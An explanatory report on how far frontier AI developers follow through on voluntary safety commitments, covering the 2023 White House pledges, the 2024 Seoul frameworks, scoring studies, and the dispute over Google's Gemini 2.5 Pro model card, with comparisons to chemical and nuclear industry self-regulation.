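# How far corporate safety commitments translate into action: AI developers compared with nuclear power, chemicals, biotechnology and aviation

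## What a safety commitment is and how follow-through is measured

A safety commitment is a company's public statement that it will take a particular safety measure, either unconditionally or under stated conditions. Companies that handle dangerous technologies have made such commitments for decades, often before any law required them to. American nuclear operators founded an institute to oversee one another's safety after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. American chemical manufacturers adopted a common safety programme in 1989, five years after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Since 2023 they have made similar promises about catastrophic risk, which is the chance that a single technology, accident or misuse will cause harm on the scale of mass death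 or worse.

Follow-through is the extent to which a company carries out a promised measure, as distinct from writing it down or publicizing it. Whether AI developers follow through less than older industries is disputed, and the dispute is hard to settle because assessors use the same words for quite different measurements.

### Kinds of commitment

Commitments fall into five kinds, which differ mostly in how easily an outsider could tell that a company had broken them. The loosest is a statement of principle. For example, in one clause of the promises the White House collected from AI companies in 2023, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). It is hard to name an action, other than abolishing the team, that would clearly breach this clause.

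A procedural commitment is a promise to carry out a specific activity. The same companies promised the White House that they would red-team their models, which means having internal and external testers try to make a model behave dangerously. An outsider can at least ask whether the tests took place, but a company can run them badly and still meet the commitment as written.

An if-then commitment applies only once a condition arises. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they are not. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that consumers cannot easily get that help from it. The level of dangerous capability that triggers the extra safeguards is called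 a capability threshold. AI companies usually publish their thresholds in a safety framework, a policy on how the company will identify, measure and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. Some frameworks have included a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready.

People who expect the danger next year and people who think it will never come can both sign a commitment of this form, which is part of its appeal. But the company itself usually runs the tests that determine whether the condition has been met. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, wrote that its thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. *Anthropic's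 RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) reports that the company also raised another problem, which is that a developer has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold when crossing it brings very costly safeguards or a pause.

Companies can also promise resources, such as money, staff or computing power. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its published safety goals. Such a figure leaves little room for interpretation, provided the company lets someone look at its accounts. The remaining kind of commitment is a governance structure, an office or body that is supposed to make the rest of the company keep its promises. For example, Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees compliance with its framework.

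### Concern, policy, disclosure and conduct

A company's chief executive may warn of catastrophe, its lawyers may approve a cautious policy, and its press office may publish a test report, whether or not its engineers ran the tests properly. Only the engineers' work is follow-through. Because that work is the hardest of the four to observe, assessors tend to score something else.

Some studies score a company's written policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores are based only on the text of the frameworks, with less credit for "may consider" than for "will". Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this method underrates companies with strong but poorly documented practices and overrates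 those that make detailed promises but don't follow through. Their example of overrating is xAI, which committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers normally publish them. The criteria also cover whether a framework includes a process, not how good that process is, so a company can earn marks for defining a threshold that is too high to catch anything.

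Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they disclosed about keeping the White House commitments. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one where they found public documents from the company showing that it had done the thing. A company's compliance score is the share of indicators that an assessor judges it to have met. But only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a zero can mean either that a company did nothing or that it did the work and did not publish it. Not publishing may even be prudent when the work is protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Wang and colleagues answer that promises made so publicly deserve public evidence. That is a fair demand, but a company that published no evidence may still have kept its promise.

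Other assessments combine many kinds of evidence into one grade. In the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies using 37 indicators. These include whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge extreme risks, how good its written framework is, which voluntary codes it has signed, how its models perform on safety tests and how it responded to serious incidents. The reviewers chose how to weight the indicators within each category. The institute says it cannot independently verify what companies report and has trouble telling whether a company has poor practices or just discloses little. The resulting letter grade is useful as an informed opinion of the company as a whole, but it is a poor guide to whether the company kept any particular promise.

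The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scoring project that also counts factors such as published safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to having assessed only the text, where Meta's wording was more explicit.

To measure a company's conduct, a reviewer needs access to information inside the company. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, sort the evidence a reviewer might use into four types. Structural evidence, such as an organisation chart, shows how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence, such as internal reports, shows how it turns those intentions into rules, and operational evidence, such as staff interviews, shows whether people follow them.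 Technical evidence comes from the code and the monitoring systems themselves. The public mostly sees structural evidence. Homewood and colleagues point out that directors and senior managers may know little more than the public, since the people who implement a framework know far more about it than anyone else. They also separate compliance from adequacy, because a company can keep a promise that was never strong enough to reduce the danger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks remained limited as of early 2026, and there were no standardised external audits, which are checks of a company's conduct by a body the company does not control.

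### Why companies promise

Pure altruism is probably a minor reason for companies to make safety commitments. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, the business strategy scholar Lenox (2003) argues that managers who spend shareholders' money on the public's behalf tend to lose their jobs or lose to cheaper rivals. Closely held private firms may be an exception if their owners accept lower returns. Lenox instead emphasises outside pressure. When legislators may be about to act, an industry that appears to police itself may persuade them to hold off. Activists can organise boycotts, bring lawsuits or obstruct the permits a new plant needs. Industry self-regulation, in which companies set rules for themselves and apply them to one another, usually arises under such pressure.

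Barnett and King (2008) argue in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that rival firms make commitments together because they share a reputation. Outsiders cannot easily tell a careful chemical firm from a careless one, so they judge the whole industry by its latest accident, and any one firm can ruin the reputation of all. Barnett and King tested this idea on 92 accidents in the American chemical industry between 1980 and 2000, tracking the share prices of other firms with chemical operations over the five days after each one. An average accident lowered the share price of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3% before Bhopal and about 1.1% after it. The effect was negligible once the industry had launched its Responsible Care programme.

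Time elapsed since the Bhopal disaster had no significant effect when Barnett and King added it to their model, which suggests that fading memories do not explain the fall. Earlier studies had also found no sign that the programme's members cut their pollution any faster than other firms. Barnett and King suspect that the fall came from outreach, such as plant tours, open-door policies and quick, reassuring responses after accidents, though they did not observe this directly. If they are right, an industry can benefit from making a promise without much change in how its plants run.

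Real concern also plays some part, perhaps a larger one among AI developers than Lenox's argument would predict. Anthropic says it wrote its framework to force its staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and to draw competitors into a "race to the top". A company's description of its own motives is weak evidence, but Anthropic can also point to the stricter safeguards it switched on in May 2025 and to the similar frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted within months of its own. Even companies that are sincere about safety still face the same competition as the rest of the industry.

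### Why promises fail

Economists name three ways collective promises go wrong. A free-riding firm stays out of the programme and avoids its costs, but still benefits from the better reputation that other firms' good conduct earns the industry. Adverse selection occurs when a programme doesn't screen applicants and so attracts the firms with the most to hide, which gain the most from a respectable membership. Lenox reports that in the chemical industry the dirtier firms were generally the ones that joined. Moral hazard arises after firms join, because members already protected by the programme's reputation have less reason to spend money on deserving it.

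Lenox thinks such programmes can survive some of this. A few large firms, which would suffer most if the industry's reputation collapsed, may keep a programme going without help from the rest because doing so still costs them less than regulation would. But to keep out firms that would join and do nothing, a programme has to monitor its members and expel those that fail to comply.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Two companies each decide whether to keep a safeguard, and keeping it costs a company 4. If only one company skips it, that company takes business worth 6 from the other. Each skip also adds an expected accident loss of 8, which the two companies share equally because customers and regulators blame both. The table shows the result for one company.

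| | Rival keeps the safeguard | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps it | −4 | −4 − 6 − 4 = −14 |
| Company skips it | 6 − 4 = 2 | −4 − 4 = −8 |

If the rival keeps the safeguard, a company gets 2 by skipping it and −4 by keeping it. If the rival skips, the company gets −8 by skipping and −14 by keeping. Each company gains 6 by skipping whatever its rival does, so both skip and end up with −8, although both would have had −4 if they had kept the safeguard. Making the careless company pay for the whole accident would reduce the gain from skipping from 6 to 2, because the company would bear 8 for its own skip instead of 4. It would still be better off skipping, since that saves the cost of the safeguard and wins or protects business.

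A penalty above 6 makes keeping the safeguard the better choice. With a penalty of 7, skipping yields −5 if the rival keeps the safeguard and −15 if the rival skips it, and keeping it yields more in both cases. This assumes that inspectors catch every skip. If they catch one in four, the company expects to pay only a quarter of the fine, so the fine must exceed 24. If an external audit raised the chance of detection to one in two, the fine would only have to exceed 12. The fine normally has to come from a regulatory backstop, a public authority that can impose penalties or closure where voluntary measures fail.

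Companies that face the same choice every year could discipline each other by threatening that if one skips the safeguard, the others will skip it in every later year. A company that cheats then gains 6 once and loses 4 in each later year, so any company that values next year's result at 60% or more of this year's does better by keeping the safeguard. The threat only works if each company can see what the others are doing, which rivals and outsiders often cannot. Lenox adds that antitrust law forbids competitors most forms of joint retaliation, and that a firm facing punishment under a voluntary programme can leave it.

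Anthropic justified dropping its pause commitment in February 2026 by arguing, in effect, that a company pausing alone would end up in the −14 cell of the table. Williams and Freund accept that the collective problem is real but worry that other developers will use the argument as an excuse.

### Judging a governance structure

Governance structures are meant to stop a company from giving in to that temptation, but they are hard to judge from outside because a committee with an impressive name may have no power. It helps to ask who appoints the committee, what information it receives, what it can block, and whether it has ever blocked anything.

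Who appoints an oversight body matters because people rarely overrule someone who can replace them. Anthropic has promised outside reviewers for some of its risk reports and wants them to be free of major conflicts of interest, but it picks them itself. Access to information also matters, because a board that relies only on the managers it supervises will learn of a breach only when they choose to report it. Anthropic's reviewers are to receive the full report or a minimally redacted one, which is better access than many directors have.

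On paper, the structures of AI companies look weakest on the power to block a decision. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI's leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, its internal safety body. The institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release against the wishes of executives. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear in most of the twelve frameworks who has the final decision or a veto. Anthropic's 2026 policy is more definite about one case. The board and a separate governing body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both approve the risk report when a decision to go ahead rests partly on how little a model adds to existing risk.

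A veto that nobody has ever used is hard to interpret, because there may have been no occasion to use it or nobody may have dared. A dated refusal is much better evidence of follow-through. Lenox describes a comparison of four trade association programmes covering more than 4,000 American firms. The programmes that avoided attracting the worst polluters had expelled members, while the less successful ones never had. The link between expulsion and success is Lenox's conjecture, but it is consistent with the calculation for the two companies.

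### Questions for every case

Comparing a reactor operator with an AI developer requires asking the same four questions about each. The first is what the company or industry promised, and why it did so then. An accident, a pending bill or a rival's announcement often explains the timing, and may hint at how long the motive will last. The second is what it then did, judged by its conduct where there is evidence of it, and otherwise by disclosures or policy text. The third is how outsiders know, whether from the company's own account, from journalists and former employees, or from an inspector with a right of entry. The fourth is what consequences the company faced for a breach, such as fines, lost business, expulsion or closure, and how they compared with what it saved by breaking the promise.

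## The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight safety promises to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI made nearly the same promises that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The timing fits Lenox's view that industries make promises when legislators may be about to act. The White House published the promises in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) and called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

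### The eight promises

The companies promised to:

1. Red-team their models, using both staff and outside experts. The tests were to cover help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication and societal harms such as discrimination.
2. Share information with governments and one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.
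3. Protect unreleased model weights by limiting access to staff who need it, watching for insider threats and storing the weights securely.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses, for example through bug bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws.
5. Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can tell where they came from.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, including its capabilities, its limitations and the results of safety tests.
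7. Prioritise research on societal risks, protect privacy and children, and empower their trust and safety teams.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and help students, workers and citizens to understand and benefit from the technology.

Promises that mentioned particular models applied only to powerful ones, and the threshold changed between rounds. The July promises covered models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then released. In September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead covered models more powerful overall than the company's own most advanced model. If the industry's best model scores 80 on some scale and a company's own best scores 60, the September wording would cover a new model from that company that scores 70, but the July wording would not.

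Both versions also used the word "current" without making clear whether the threshold was fixed at signing or rose with each release. If it rose, a July signatory that always stayed slightly behind the leader would never have had to give anyone a test report. The September version was looser in another respect, since companies had to give attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

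Neither version included penalties. Fortune (2023) reported that some of the promises called for third-party oversight, but without details of who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

### How the scoring worked

Since the White House had set up no way of monitoring the promises, Wang and colleagues checked them by applying their 30 yes-or-no indicators to all 16 companies, which made 480 judgements. They used only documents that the companies had released by 31 December 2024. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so that each company controlled the evidence about itself. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as o1 for OpenAI.

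Two of the four authors scored every pair independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. All four then settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call the 76% substantial agreement, but two people awarding points at random to about half the pairs would agree half the time, so the scorers had to use a good deal of judgement in applying the indicators. Wang and colleagues blame this mostly on the vague wording of the promises.

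OpenAI's score for protecting model weights shows how the rubric works. Wang and colleagues split this promise into three indicators:

| What earns the point | What OpenAI had published | Point |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls specifically around the weights, beyond general good practice | It had created secure research environments that protect model weights | 1 |
| A programme to detect insider threats to its models or AI services | No evidence found | 0 |
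| Access to the weights only for staff whose role requires it | It had built a service that manages access to sensitive resources, including model weights | 1 |

OpenAI scored two points out of three, or 67%. Anthropic also scored 67%, but for different reasons. It had described its security controls and an insider risk programme, and it lost the point for access because its policy discussed access management without mentioning model weights.

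### The results

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77%, Microsoft at 73%, and Amazon and Meta at 67% each. IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50% each, and Cohere 43%. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each scored 37%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. These figures reflect what companies had published by the end of 2024. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, July 2026) reported that companies were backing away from earlier promises.

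The scores varied even more between promises than between most of the companies:

| Promise | Average score | Indicator met most often | Indicator met least often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | Three of the four (15 companies each) | Marking audio (14) |
| Public reporting | 64% | Capabilities (16) | Severe-risk evaluations; adversarial test results (5 each) |
| Societal risk research | 55% | Safety research (12) | Empowered trust and safety team (2) |
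| Information sharing | 53% | Joining a forum (16) | Sharing with government (2) |
| Red-teaming | 35% | External testing (8) | Covering every listed risk (2) |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | Supporting research (9) | Helping citizens understand AI (0) |
| Rewarding outside reports | 34% | Adding AI to an existing bounty (7) | Setting up a new bounty or prize (4) |
| Security of model weights | 17% | Security controls (4) | Insider threat programme (1) |

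Eleven companies scored zero on the security of model weights. This count includes Palantir, although the detailed tables give it full marks by default because it does not appear to develop frontier models. Including that credit raises the average for this category to 23% and Palantir's overall score to 47%.

The average score for marking content is also inflated, because Wang and colleagues automatically gave the full four points each to the half of the companies that did not make models that generate audio or images. The other eight companies still averaged 84%. Excluding all automatic points lowers the overall average from 53% to about 50%.

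Many of the 30 indicators have little to do with catastrophic risk. The twelve most closely related to it cover red-teaming, information sharing, model weight security, and the publication of safety evaluations and adversarial test results. These twelve average about 36%, compared with 64% for the other eighteen. Which indicators belong in the first group is debatable, but adding those on bug bounties and safety research raises its average only to 38%.

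The companies closest to the frontier scored above this low average. OpenAI and Anthropic each met 11 of the 12 indicators, Google and Microsoft met seven each, and Amazon and Meta met six each. The other ten companies met about two each on average, including membership of a government-run consortium that all 16 had joined. Several of these ten mainly sold software built on AI and probably had less reason to worry about catastrophe.

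### Silence and inaction

OpenAI's score of zero on insider threats could mean that it had no programme for detecting them, or that it had an excellent one and kept it private so that insiders couldn't learn how to evade it. If OpenAI did have a programme, publishing a short description might have raised its score on weight security from 67% to 100% without making the weights any safer.

Some companies received zeros because their evidence was incomplete. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them because it had not shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Meta had announced that it intended to detect insider threats but had not shown that it was doing so.

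Weight security best illustrates how large the error could be. The 16 companies had 48 chances to earn a point and earned 8, not counting Palantir's automatic credit. If, for illustration, a quarter of the 40 zeros were given for safeguards that the companies actually had, and one of the 8 points was based on an exaggerated document, the companies would be taking 10 + 7 = 17 of the 48 measures, or 35%, twice the published figure. If half of the zeros were wrong, the result would be 56%.

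Many of these zeros probably reflect a lack of disclosure rather than a lack of security, because companies have commercial reasons to guard their weights anyway. Google lost the point for security controls because Wang and colleagues found no information about them for its Gemini models, but it is unlikely to have left such valuable files unprotected. Meta's case is more complicated because it publishes the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, so the promise matters only until each release.

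Disclosures can also make a company look better than it is. A year after the first signing, researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed companies for AI Lab Watch, said OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for rewarding outside reports, citing a 2023 OpenAI document as evidence that the bounty covered such problems. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and a scorer who reads only company documents cannot tell which is right.

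Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for good steps even when their other practices undermined those steps. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

On the problem of silence, Wang and colleagues argue that earning the public's trust was one of the commitments' three stated aims, and that companies cannot earn it by complying in secret. They also point out that no company met all three indicators on model weight security, but each indicator was met by at least one company. This suggests that the others could have disclosed more without helping anyone steal the weights.

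This response is strongest for the promise on public reporting, because the companies had promised disclosure itself. The red-teaming promise also covered disclosure of testing procedures. A company that disclosed nothing about a model covered by these promises therefore broke them, however careful its private work. The response is weaker for insider threats, because the companies had promised to run a programme, not to describe one.

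### Early and late signatories

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the difference, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the cut-off. They suspect the commitments suited the first group's existing business practices better. Apple's 13% is less informative because Apple had only about five months to publish evidence.

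The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. All six members signed in July, but Inflection's score suggests that the signing date does not explain the difference. Inflection also signed in July and scored 37%, below the average for the September signatories. Forum membership itself earned each of the six two points for sharing information, but that accounts for only about 7 of the 33 percentage points between the groups.

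The companies building the most capable models were the first to sign the White House commitments and published the most evidence. So, at least on paper, the commitments did not mainly attract the worst performers, whereas Lenox reports that voluntary programmes in the chemical industry did.

### Whether the kept promises suited business

Companies often kept the promises that required little of them or helped them sell their products. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. All but Apple published a list of prohibited uses, which probably also helps the company when a customer misuses its product.

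Public reporting allows the clearest comparison, because companies cannot fulfil that commitment privately. All 16 companies publicly described their models' capabilities, but only five published evaluations of severe risks such as help with weapons, and only five published the results of adversarial testing. Amazon, Google and Meta described how they had done such testing but did not publish the results. Companies could argue that some of the flagship models were too weak to be covered by the commitments, especially under the July wording.

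But convenience doesn't fully explain the scores. A bug bounty is fairly cheap and brings good publicity, yet the average score for rewarding outside reports was 34%. Building AI for medicine or climate research is also attractive to companies, but the score for that promise was just as low, partly because the rubric excluded ordinary commercial work. For example, Amazon got no point for selling AI services to drug developers.

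It is also unclear how much the promises changed what companies did. The law firm Slaughter and May noted in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies would red-team their models before release anyway, and that several already published some information about them. Wang and colleagues do not estimate what companies would have done without the promises, and they recommend that future commitments require companies to report this. So although a high score is good evidence that a company disclosed information, it is poor evidence that the White House caused the disclosure.

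The companies said they were making good progress. Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players*, reported that they said they were working to fulfil the promises by giving the government and the public information about their technologies. When Transformer asked Meta about self-replication, one of the dangers listed in the red-teaming promise, a spokesperson said Meta did not test for it specifically but did test for autonomous cyber capabilities, which might be a precursor.

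Wang and colleagues rejected some of the companies' accounts. Meta, for example, claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues required sharing beyond public disclosure. They praised Anthropic for a web page that listed the actions it had taken on each commitment, though they did not treat the page as proof that Anthropic had kept its commitments.

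A company that broke one of these promises faced no penalty beyond bad publicity, and even the publicity came late, because Wang and colleagues published their scores more than two years after the first signing.

### The election accord

A similar review of another voluntary pledge found many of the same problems. In February 2024, 27 AI companies and social media platforms signed an accord in Munich on deceptive AI-generated content in elections. Its eight commitments included detecting such content, responding to it and being open with the public about these efforts. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reviewed the results a year later.

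Companies had three chances to report progress: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update for the accord's website that September, and a request from the Brennan Center in December. According to the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, fewer than half contributed to the website, and twelve replied to the Brennan Center. Across the three opportunities, companies addressed an average of 66% of their commitments. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, ElevenLabs and LG AI Research responded every time.

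In *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not met, and accepted the companies' claims without verifying them. It used a "not applicable" rating where a commitment didn't fit a company's products, which avoids the automatic points that inflated some of the White House scores. But its "not met" rating didn't distinguish silence from inaction. It gave 65.5% of these ratings because a company submitted no report, and the rest because a report left out the commitment. Not reporting broke the companies' promise of openness, but it didn't prove that they had failed to detect or label deceptive content.

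Ratings depended heavily on what a company chose to write. Google's website update mentioned support for media literacy in general terms and was rated "partly met" on educating the public. Its letter to Warner described election information panels and €25 million in funding, and was rated "met" on the same commitment.

The Brennan Center acknowledged that no direct evidence showed AI-generated disinformation had changed the outcome of a major election. This lack of evidence doesn't show that the accord worked, because the companies had not agreed on how to measure success and outsiders could not audit their claims. For future accords, the Brennan Center proposed that signatories pay into a common fund for audits, with independent experts supervising the auditors.

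## The 2024 Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks they produced

In May 2024, ten months after the first White House promises, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. This promise had a deadline, unlike the White House ones, and anyone could check whether a company had kept it by looking for the document.

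Nine of the sixteen had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were xAI, Mistral from France, Zhipu AI from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia) joined later.

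### What the companies signed

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, reproduces the full text of the Seoul commitments. The central one takes an if-then form. Each company would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, explain how it chose the thresholds, and give examples of situations that would cross them. It would also describe its safeguards and what it would do if a model reached a threshold. "In the extreme", the companies committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

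The companies also promised to assess risks before deploying a model, to assign staff and resources to the work, and to report publicly on how they were carrying it out. They agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments took part in assessing their models. They also reaffirmed most of the White House promises, including the promise to report publicly what their models can and cannot do.

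The text left the companies a lot of room and set no penalties. They chose their own thresholds, although it had to be possible to tell whether a model had breached one. They could withhold information if publishing it would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and nobody else was appointed to judge that. They could change their approach as long as they published their reasons. The promises about models covered only those that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, so companies slightly behind the leaders could avoid them, as they could under the July 2023 White House wording.

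### Who published a framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. Naver published one later in 2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in early February 2025, within days of the deadline. xAI had only a draft by then and released its final version that August. Magic and Nvidia, which joined after Seoul, have published frameworks.

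Six signatories had not published a safety framework when METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* last listed them: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists IBM and Samsung separately because IBM only summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices. So ten of the original sixteen companies eventually published a framework for severe risks, as did two of the four that joined later. Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still had none in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

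The companies did worse on a stricter test, reported in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). A watchdog group checked them against each part of the Seoul commitments, and most of the sixteen failed, including Mistral, Meta and xAI. But the test was all-or-nothing, so Meta, which had published a detailed framework, got the same result as Mistral, which had published nothing.

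xAI's case shows why the existence of a document is not enough. Its draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose cyber capabilities exceeded those in the draft, and in August it published a final framework without them, as Stelling and colleagues point out. The final version does have other numerical thresholds. The sequence doesn't prove that xAI removed the old ones because Grok 4 had crossed them, but a company that can rewrite its thresholds after a release is hardly bound by them.

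### What a framework contains

A typical framework starts with a few ways a model could cause a catastrophe. The most common are helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, and automating AI research so that progress outpaces safeguards. For each, the company sets a capability threshold and lists the tests and protections that go with it.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes a version of OpenAI's framework that sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then have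 safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021, a fixed baseline that shows how much risk has increased in total. Some companies instead measure a model's risk relative to their competitors' models, which can hide a gradual increase. If each of ten successive models adds 5% to the risk that earlier ones already pose, no single release looks important, but together they raise the risk by 63%.

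METR counted nine common elements in the twelve published frameworks as of December 2025:

| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
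| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

The elements that every company included were the easiest to promise. Half of the companies lacked a condition for halting development or one for halting deployment, and Cohere lacked both, although it had committed in Seoul not to build or release a model whose risks it could not control. Cohere's framework focuses on other dangers, such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. Cohere explains that it leaves out more speculative risks, such as AI systems replicating themselves, because the methods for studying them are still immature. Most companies give no reason when they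 leave out a risk.

METR's count records whether an element is present, not how firm it is. Several of the pause commitments it found have since become weaker.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google published its framework on time, but in 2025 critics accused it of breaking other parts of the Seoul text. On 25 March it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Google said the model beat rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Fortune (2025) reported two weeks later that the missing model card appeared to violate promises Google had made to the American government and at international summits.

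Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, had told the news site TechCrunch on 3 April that the release was "experimental". Doshi said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model was ready for full launch. But TIME reported that Google had by then made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with specific test results. In it, Google concluded that the model had made significant but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

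That August, 60 British parliamentarians called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the outside testers for each release (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo "rigorous safety checks", some of them by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 with the institute and with three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. However, the institute got access only after the public release.

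Whether Google broke its word depends on which promise one looks at:

| Seoul promise | What Google did | Was it a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | It says it tested the model before release, though the UK institute received it afterwards | There is no clear evidence of one |
| Publicly report capabilities and limitations | It published a short card after 22 days and detailed results after 34 | The text set no deadline, so the delay broke the purpose of the promise more clearly than its wording |
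| Explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part | It mentioned unnamed testers after 34 days and identified them to a journalist after five months | Probably, at least until August |

Even PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* accuses Google of violating only "the spirit" of the commitment on assessing risks. The critics have a stronger case about the word "experimental". Assessing a model before deployment is meant to protect the people who will use it, and this model had hundreds of millions of users regardless of its label. Google also could not easily argue that the model was outside the definition of frontier AI while advertising it as the best available.

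xAI did worse than Google. By late August, it still had not published a safety report for Grok 4. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool that February but took 22 days to publish a report on it, and declined to publish one for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI's British branch, said the group had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London.

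The dispute brought Google some bad publicity. More than a year later, Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google was withholding its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. Holding back a model probably costs a company much more than publishing a document on time, so this is better evidence of caution than anything Google did in the 2025 dispute. It does not show whether Google will report promptly on the models it does release.

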